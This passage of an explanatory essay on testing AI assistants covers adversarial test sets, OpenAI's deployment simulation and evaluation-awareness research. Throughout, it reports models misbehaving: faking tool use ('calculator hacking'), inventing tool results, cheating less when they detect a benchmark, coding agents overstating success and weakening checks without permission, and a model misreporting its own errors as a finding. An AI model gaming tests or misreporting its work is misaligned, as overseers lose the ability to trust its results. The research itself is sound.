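where p is the share of the question's tested variants that failed, n is the number of times the program has developed it, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much the program favours unexplored questions. Suppose N = 12 and β = 0.5. A question with six failures in ten variants scores 0.85, and one with a single failure in two variants scores 1.06. The program therefore develops the second, because so few tests say little about how often its variants fail.

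A language model describes what went wrong in each error, and the program clusters errors that have both similar questions and similar descriptions. For each cluster, the model then gets a few typical failures and some borderline failures, each paired with the most similar question that was answered correctly. It uses these to describe the weakness. The correct answers keep the description from becoming too broad. For example, if the council's assistant fails on renewals after a house move but succeeds on renewals after a change of car, the weakness is probably in handling changes of address, not renewals generally.

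Huang and colleagues found more groups of errors with this method than with existing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors formed 11 groups instead of two, and Llama 3.1 8B's formed 19 instead of four. Llama had about 240 grouped errors in both cases, so the extra groups don't simply come from finding more errors. But across five models, between 32% and 51% of the errors fitted no group. Some of these may be one-off mistakes, and others may belong to weaknesses that the search hadn't explored enough.

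### Why the results give no failure rate

ProbeLLM and two other automated methods started from the same general-knowledge test and looked for questions that Llama 3.1 8B would get wrong. The model got 86% of the questions wrong when ProbeLLM wrote them, and 67% and 46% with the other two methods. Because the model was the same each time, these percentages depend heavily on how well each method finds difficult questions, and they don't measure how often the model fails in real use.

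Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that anyone could build a test entirely from a model's own errors. The model would score zero on that test, however rarely it makes mistakes. Estimating how often residents get wrong answers requires questions that resemble theirs, and OpenAI has compared difficult prompts with replayed conversations for this purpose.

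### Whether selected questions rank models fairly

A team choosing between two models might not need to know how often each one fails, only which one is better. Selecting questions because a model failed them can distort this comparison too. Suppose models A and B each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including five that both get wrong. If the team keeps only the 20 questions that A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores 75%, although they did equally well on the full set.

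When Bowman and Dahl wrote, researchers were starting to replace tests that had become too easy with questions that a particular model had answered incorrectly. They argued that failure by current models is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. A new model can rank first by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the set lacks the questions that would expose them. Choosing questions this way also leaves out skills that the earlier model has mastered, so the test no longer checks whether a new model has them.

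In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions from four datasets. In one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80–90%. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking changed depending on which one had done the filtering. Much of this was probably noise, because the scores were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. But models also did much worse when they shared a base model with the filter, which noise doesn't explain.

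Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset whose writers tried to make a model answer incorrectly and could see immediately whether it had. The questions were harder for every model, and apparently hardest for the one the writers had tried to fool. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because there were so few datasets of this kind.

Many recent tests choose questions using a panel of models instead of one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a panel still disadvantages its own members. Suppose four models try each question, and the test keeps those that fewer than two get right. If exactly one of the first three models gets a question right, the test drops the question if the fourth also gets it right and keeps it if the fourth gets it wrong. So if the test scores the same answers it used to choose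 the questions, a model can never score higher as a panel member than it would if an outside model took its place on the panel.

The practical effect seems to be smaller for strong models. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that the penalty persisted when models answered in a different prompt format. When one family of models made up half the panel, the family's other models also did slightly worse. On the questions kept by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, the unexpected changes in ranking were mostly among models that scored close to chance and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family had half the votes. Li could not establish any reversal in ranking among the panel's models and models unrelated to them.

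SimpleQA is a well-known example of selection against one company's models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had people write its 4,326 short factual questions. The writers saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. OpenAI also tested Anthropic's models to check that the questions weren't hard only for its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. Selecting against OpenAI's models can't explain GPT-4o's lead and may have made it smaller. A larger complication is that Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%.

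Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions whose stored answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong stored answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. The model fails 98 of those and will probably be marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% of the original set to 17% of the questions kept. To catch such errors, a second person answered each SimpleQA question independently, and the SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the final set is still wrong or ambiguous. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found incorrect answers, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

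Some evidence suggests that model rankings can stay largely the same when questions are chosen to cause failure. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) generated a bias test automatically and varied how strongly a question had to elicit bias to be kept. The order of the models hardly changed. However, this tests the effect of how strict the selection is, not of which models it targets.

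Rankings can also be unreliable when the questions weren't chosen to make particular models fail. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared tools that measure bias and found that they could detect it but ranked the models differently. When the researchers added six weaker models, only two of six tools rated the weaker group as more biased than the leading models. The paper's preferred explanation is that the tools measure different things.

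To make comparisons with adversarial questions fairer, Bowman and Dahl suggest measuring how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. A council choosing between two assistants could give the same testers an hour with each, alternating which they try first, and count the failures that an independent marker confirms. The result would still depend on the testers, but neither assistant would get questions chosen because the other had failed them.

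### When one failure is enough

These objections matter much less to someone who wants to repair an assistant. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant tells people who will be homeless tonight to wait until the housing office opens on Monday, although the council runs an emergency line. These people send one in 10,000 questions, so at 2,000 questions a week, about ten of them a year would get this advice. The council doesn't need to know whether the true number is five or 15, because a single confirmed reply shows that the fault exists. Leaving even one person on the street would be far worse than the effort of correcting it.

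Frequency matters again when developers must choose which faults to fix first, or when a repair has side effects. For example, if the car assistant asked fewer unnecessary questions, it might also guess wrongly more often. BMW would need to know how often real drivers encounter each problem to tell whether the change was an improvement.

Before fixing a failure, a team should check that the reply is wrong, that it comes up again when someone repeats the question, and that a real user might ask something similar. The team also needs a record that lets it test the fix. Four AI evaluation specialists who reviewed the shopping assistant's results for Park and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack would still work after a fix. They also wanted to see what testers had tried without success, because a list of the system's failures doesn't show how much of it has been tested.

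A team can fix the answer to one wording and leave the weakness in place, so repeating the original question isn't enough. The council would also have to try new questions about emergency housing and rerun its regression tests. Huang and colleagues ran similar checks after training two models on errors that ProbeLLM had found. The models improved on a separate set of error-prone questions and did no worse on general tests. The gains grew up to about 150–200 training examples and then fell slightly, possibly because the models were learning too narrow a set of errors.

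## Can recorded conversations predict failures before release?

Suppose the council's assistant has been in service for six months, and the council wants to switch it to a newer language model. At 2,000 questions a week, that gives the council a record of about 50,000 questions in residents' own words. The council can give these to the new model and examine the replies before any resident sees them, a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI published a large study of the method in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, along with a shorter account for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

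### How the method works

The researchers find three faults in ordinary safety evaluations. The prompts cover too few of the ways people use a model, their writers pick them because they are difficult or likely to cause failure, and models often recognise them as tests. Deployment simulation tries to avoid all three by using real conversations:

1. Sample recent conversations with the old model at random, each up to one of the user's messages, such as "permit runs out friday but ive moved, same zone, do i start again".
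2. Remove the old model's reply to that message and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model, the one being considered for release, write a new reply under conditions as close as possible to real use.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
5. Count how often each listed kind of failure occurs, and use that share as a forecast of its rate after release.
6. After release, count again in real conversations with the same grading method, and compare.

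Random sampling avoids biased selection, so the share of bad replies can serve as an estimate of the failure rate. A large sample also widens coverage, because residents ask about things the staff never thought of. Coverage helps only if someone notices the failures, so the method includes a search for new kinds. Because the messages are real and the conditions realistic, the model has few signs that it is being tested. Counting failures after release shows how well these steps worked.

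OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models in the GPT-5 series. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven of these concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The list doesn't include ordinary mistakes. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A wrong permit fee wouldn't count if nothing in the model's reasoning contradicted it, so the council would need its own grader to check replies against its documents. OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a model's replies, but its evidence concerns the 20 on the list.

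The search for new kinds of failure has succeeded once. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking. They found afterwards that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers take this as evidence that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000. That conclusion assumes that the search detects every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so detecting it is little evidence that the search is that sensitive.

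### Predicting whether a problem will grow

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 behaviours. Over three changes of model, this gave 27 chances to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of them, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

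Extremist content accounts for much of the difference. All four models scored 0.0% unsafe on the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change all three times. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10. The simulation's success on extremism also rests on very few replies. Its rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4, which would be a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

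The challenging prompts are less useful for predicting how often something will happen. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, but only 0.039% of its replies in real use contained hateful content. To convert such scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to each behaviour's scores and real rates for three earlier models. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The line was fitted to only three points, so a better conversion might narrow the gap.

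### Comparison with assuming no change

The simulation had a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. One can also forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table compares some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
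|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. If N is the number of replies and K the number that show a behaviour, the score for a forecast rate p is

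−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count more probable. Common behaviours affect the average most. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation lost the most on fabricated facts and gained almost as much on tool results. It would have scored better overall if fabricated facts had been excluded, so the result depends heavily on a few behaviours.

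The two methods also have similar median errors. The simulation's was about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4, and judging by the published rates, assuming no change would have given about the same. But the simulation made fewer large errors. It was off by more than twofold on five behaviours, compared with seven for assuming no change.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation was closer than a no-change forecast for eight of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because choosing those behaviours guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least 1.5-fold. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Of the other nine behaviours, the simulation was closer for only three. But it correctly predicted that false statements about tools would roughly triple, which a developer could have acted on and a no-change forecast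 could never have predicted.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from real use had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies through different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. They would need another round of forecasts to show that the correction works.

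### Which forecasts came before the results

The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which account for nine of the 13 cases above, were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the results. They then found and corrected two errors in their comparison figures. In the table, p is the probability that, if neither method were better, the average advantage would be at least as large as the one observed.

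| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections, with results known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The April forecasts were a fair test of the improved method, because nobody could adjust them to fit the results. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which weren't significantly better than either alternative. One of the errors had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. After correction, the advantage over them still has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the paper says it can't count as confirmation. OpenAI's shorter account simply describes the GPT-5.4 predictions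 as pre-registered.

### Can a model tell a replay from a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% of transcripts from standard tests of mathematics, programming and deception. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

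The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before replying. That reasoning explicitly mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the tests for scheming.

These measures have gaps. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether something is a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence, because a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models studied almost never mentioned being tested, but this doesn't show whether they had noticed.

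The replays also had an advantage over a real forecast, because they used GPT-5.2's own conversations, where the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, a new model would continue an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies weren't its own. The replays probably still look much less like tests than the standard evaluations do, since they otherwise consist of real messages.

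### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognizing a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behavior, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how often it does. *WARP* tested six leading models as browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, on benchmarks that plant malicious instructions for the agents to find. On one benchmark, adding a sentence that told the models they were being evaluated reduced the share of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral sentence of the same length did not reduce it.

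Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, because it took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

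Other researchers have changed models' awareness of being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a 2025 experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Removing thoughts about evaluation from a model's written reasoning led to more covert misbehaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments that strengthened or weakened models' awareness by altering their internal activity. In one example, weakening the awareness led a model to carry out a harmful request it had previously refused, but in another, strengthening it had the same result.

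*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether thoughts about evaluation change a model's behaviour. It cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding such thoughts to open-weight models' reasoning barely changed their behaviour on benchmarks. It also cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which such thoughts made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

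Part of the disagreement may come from what the test appears to be for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true objective, or a false one, moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for Qwen3-32B, which complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

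Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models in their study did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. An evaluation can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. Because the error can go either way, a developer can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, so it makes sense to use tests that models don't recognise as tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists making tests more like real use as one remedy.

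A test can give the wrong forecast even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch, and gives the example of a cybersecurity test that seems real to the model but doesn't resemble its later work. This is probably why the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong. The largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the live service, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.4 had noticed it was being tested.

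### What replaying conversations can't show

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case. If it contains none, the rate could still be as high as about one in 67,000, according to the rule of three. The council's 50,000 recorded questions would include about five from people who will be homeless tonight. Staff could read the new model's replies to all five, but they couldn't estimate a failure rate from so few. OpenAI suggests including more risky conversations in the sample and then correcting the estimate for their over-representation. It also says developers still need adversarial tests for rare but serious failures.

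Before the assistant first launched, the council had no conversations to replay. It could have used emails to its staff, but people may write differently to a person than to a chatbot. A new feature creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If the next version can submit permit applications, the old conversations will contain few requests to do so, because residents knew that the assistant couldn't.

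Residents will also respond to the new model, whereas a replay stops after one reply. If the model asks what kind of permit the resident has, it will get no answer. In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns. But a replay also puts the new model in a conversation that the old one has shaped. A flattering model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might lead a user towards a bad decision over ten exchanges, but a replay would show only its tenth reply, after an older model had handled the first nine exchanges.

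Usage changes even while the model stays the same. In the study, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest that sampling only the most recent conversations could make forecasts more accurate.

Assistants that use tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real messages, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated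 one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. The council's assistant only searches documents, so a copy of the collection from the time of each conversation would replace most of this setup.

The data also leave out many users. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying information first. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those kinds of use.

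Finally, a forecast can match the later count when both are wrong. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies misbehave, and the grader catches all of them but also flags one good reply in 10,000. It will flag about 20 per 100,000 before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though the flagged rate is twice the true one. Checking a sample of the flagged replies by hand would expose this error, and checking unflagged ones might reveal failures that the grader misses. Some graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

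### Public conversations and outside checks

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private logs, so the researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection. The Allen Institute for AI gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to share their conversations. The original release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which searched 100,000 of them for failures.

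OpenAI replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, the average error on honesty-related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly which problems are common, but should be cautious about using it to rank two similar models.

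WildChat has several known weaknesses as a sample of real use:

- Heavy users are over-represented, and some sensitive personal information remained after anonymisation, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of nearly identical automated prompts, which add less information than the same number of separate questions.
- A newer release runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that its public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Those may be the ones most likely to draw harmful replies.
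- *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in activity late in the newer release, much of it not real conversation, and used only data from before September 2024.

The most recent WildChat data are therefore the least trustworthy. OpenAI's researchers add that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

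No independent group seems to have replicated the forecasts so far. An outside group could replay WildChat with a released model, but to check the result it would need the model's real rates, which only the developer can measure. OpenAI still uses the method and lists it in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out plans for a six-week independent review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

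*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, measured misbehaviour directly in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, partly to avoid evaluation awareness. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. The study makes no forecasts, and the two collections may differ in their models and tasks as well as their users. But a forecast of overstated success for Transluce's staff, based on the public sessions, could have been nearly 20 times the actual rate.

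## How can a test set be built and marked so that failures show?

Known answers are popular because they make marking quick. Once staff have written down the answers to the council's 50 questions, they can check a new version of the assistant in about an hour. At three minutes per reply, marking replies to the 50,000 questions recorded from residents in six months would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A team that has time only for quick marking will tend to pick questions with short, settled answers, and it will have anticipated most of those questions.

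Software engineers call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term to cases where the right output is unknown, ambiguous or too laborious to work out. The council has all three kinds of case. Nobody knows whether the 1974 canal mooring counts as an address until a lawyer has read the agreement. The question about moving house is ambiguous because the resident doesn't mention the type of permit. A council tax reduction depends on so many household details that a benefits officer might need half an hour to calculate one.

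A test's stored answers can be wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, audited its difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same.

### Written criteria and expert markers

The resident who moved house wrote, "permit runs out friday but ive moved, same zone, do i start again". Many different replies would be good, but someone from the parking office could write criteria that they should all meet:

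1. The reply tells the resident to transfer the permit to the new address.
2. It warns that the permit will still expire on Friday.
3. It explains how to renew online, with proof of address.
4. It doesn't invent a fee, a deadline or a period of grace.

A reply that misses only the second criterion scores 75%, but the resident may not realise that the renewal is urgent and could get a parking fine on Saturday. The parking office therefore also has to decide which criteria a reply must meet to pass.

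Criteria can look complete and still pass bad work. *RubricCraft* (2026) tested criteria written by a language model for spreadsheet tasks whose correct results were known. Simple criteria passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs. Criteria from a more careful method, based on where different solutions to a task diverge, still passed 29.5%. They also failed less of the nearly complete work, 2.4% compared with 6.6%.

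Experts can notice faults that no criterion mentions. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs to the staff's own standards. It gave them 11 tasks from its work, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help and about as much context as a new employee would receive (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of criteria that the work met.

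The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failing score, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its report then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that a report existed and contained results would have passed this one.

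Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among them, though they were the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model could therefore rank at the top of the index and still not do Epoch's work well enough.

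One likely reason is that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to mark, as Hong and colleagues point out. But Epoch's tasks were few and came from one organisation, which judged the work partly by its own taste in charts, so another employer might have accepted some of it. Epoch had also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing such tasks focuses the test on failures, but it makes the average score lower than it would be on a fair sample of Epoch's work.

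### Criteria that change during marking

People often don't know what they want from a reply until they have read several. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine programmers building automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out the names of people, organisations and other things in 100 tweets. The programmers graded some outputs as good or bad. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and looked for checks that agreed with the grades.

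Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also changed what their existing criteria meant. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift and describes a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

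Adding a criterion usually means the marker has learned something. Relaxing one, for example from "all" to "most", is harder to interpret, because the stricter rule may have been pedantic or the marker may have got used to the model's faults. If the council's staff relax a criterion because the assistant keeps failing it, the score will rise even though the assistant hasn't improved.

Later studies found similar changes outside programming. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who marked a model's replies confused correctness with depth and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources cited. By the second round they knew the criteria better but weren't necessarily more accurate. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that was building a chatbot. Experts who saw its replies next to an automatic grader's scores disagreed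 with some of the scores. Later the developers did some of the marking themselves because they thought they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. This saved the experts time, but the developers were then judging their own work.

Experts' comments on real work can improve the marking criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used experts' comments on documents to revise an initial set of criteria. In five of six fields, the revised set covered more of a reference set, but on average it also included slightly more unnecessary material.

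A team can also measure how much its markers' standards have changed and correct for it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which the same people rated research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated as controls. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the controls from that person's later ratings. Suppose a member of the council's staff rates an old set of replies 3.0 in March and 3.4 in June. If the old assistant's replies averaged 3.2 in March and the new assistant's average 3.8 in June, the change in marking accounts for 0.4 of the apparent gain of 0.6, and only 0.2 is due to the assistant.

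The council could therefore have staff read some practice replies before settling the criteria. One of the nine programmers suggested making everyone look at 20 first. Staff would then keep the criteria fixed for the real test, and if they had to change one, they would re-mark the earlier replies.

### Models as markers

A language model can apply written criteria to thousands of replies in an afternoon. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds such graders:

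1. Interviewers show senior experts real replies and ask how they judge them.
2. A small group turns the interviews into written standards.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the grader until it reproduces the experts' labels. They don't change the standards to suit it.
5. They compare the grader with the experts on replies that they had set aside.

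Forum AI tried this on AI systems' news reporting. The table gives the results for the replies set aside. Krippendorff's α measures agreement between markers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Its scale differs from F1's, so the two columns can't be compared directly.

| Judgement | Experts with each other (α) | Grader with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source a citation is | 0.83 | 0.81 |
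| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether a reply is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral reply leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These averages give more weight to common categories. If all six source types count equally, the grader's F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.75, so it is weaker on some of the less common types. It also judged whole replies less reliably than single citations. Its overall sourcing scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

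Forum AI also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own graders for source quality. These graders' agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the calibrated grader, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding experts' reasoning is the critical step. But the agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision, while the calibrated grader was repeatedly adjusted against such labels. The labels alone might explain much of the difference. Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that companies can't credibly grade their own products, which applies equally to Forum AI's test of its own grader.

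Graders sometimes pay little attention to the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, kept each reply the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have changed. Only 16.8% did for replies by Google's Gemma, and 32.2% for replies by Meta's Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand but did not claim that every one was a true reversal. Still, faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. The grader probably often judged whether the reply seemed good in general. The council could run this check in a few minutes by reversing "warns that the permit will still expire on Friday" and seeing whether the verdicts change.

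Adding more graders doesn't correct a weakness they all share, such as a preference for fluent writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, therefore argues that agreement among model graders isn't enough to validate them, and that researchers should compare the graders' marks with people's marks or with results on the task itself. A grader may also favour models related to it. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* describes a grader based on GPT-5 that agreed less with experts when it marked work by strong OpenAI models.

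The same source reports that this grader agreed with experts 66% of the time on complex professional work, and that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A grader could agree with experts more than 71% of the time, so this one may have more room to improve than the 5-point gap suggests. Suppose every judgement has two possible outcomes and experts make independent mistakes. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time will agree about 71% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), and a perfect grader would agree with each of them 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right in about 75% of cases.

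A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. Let s be the share of wrong replies that the grader fails, and f the share of good replies that it fails by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the grader fails a share q = ps + (1 − p)f of all replies, so

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

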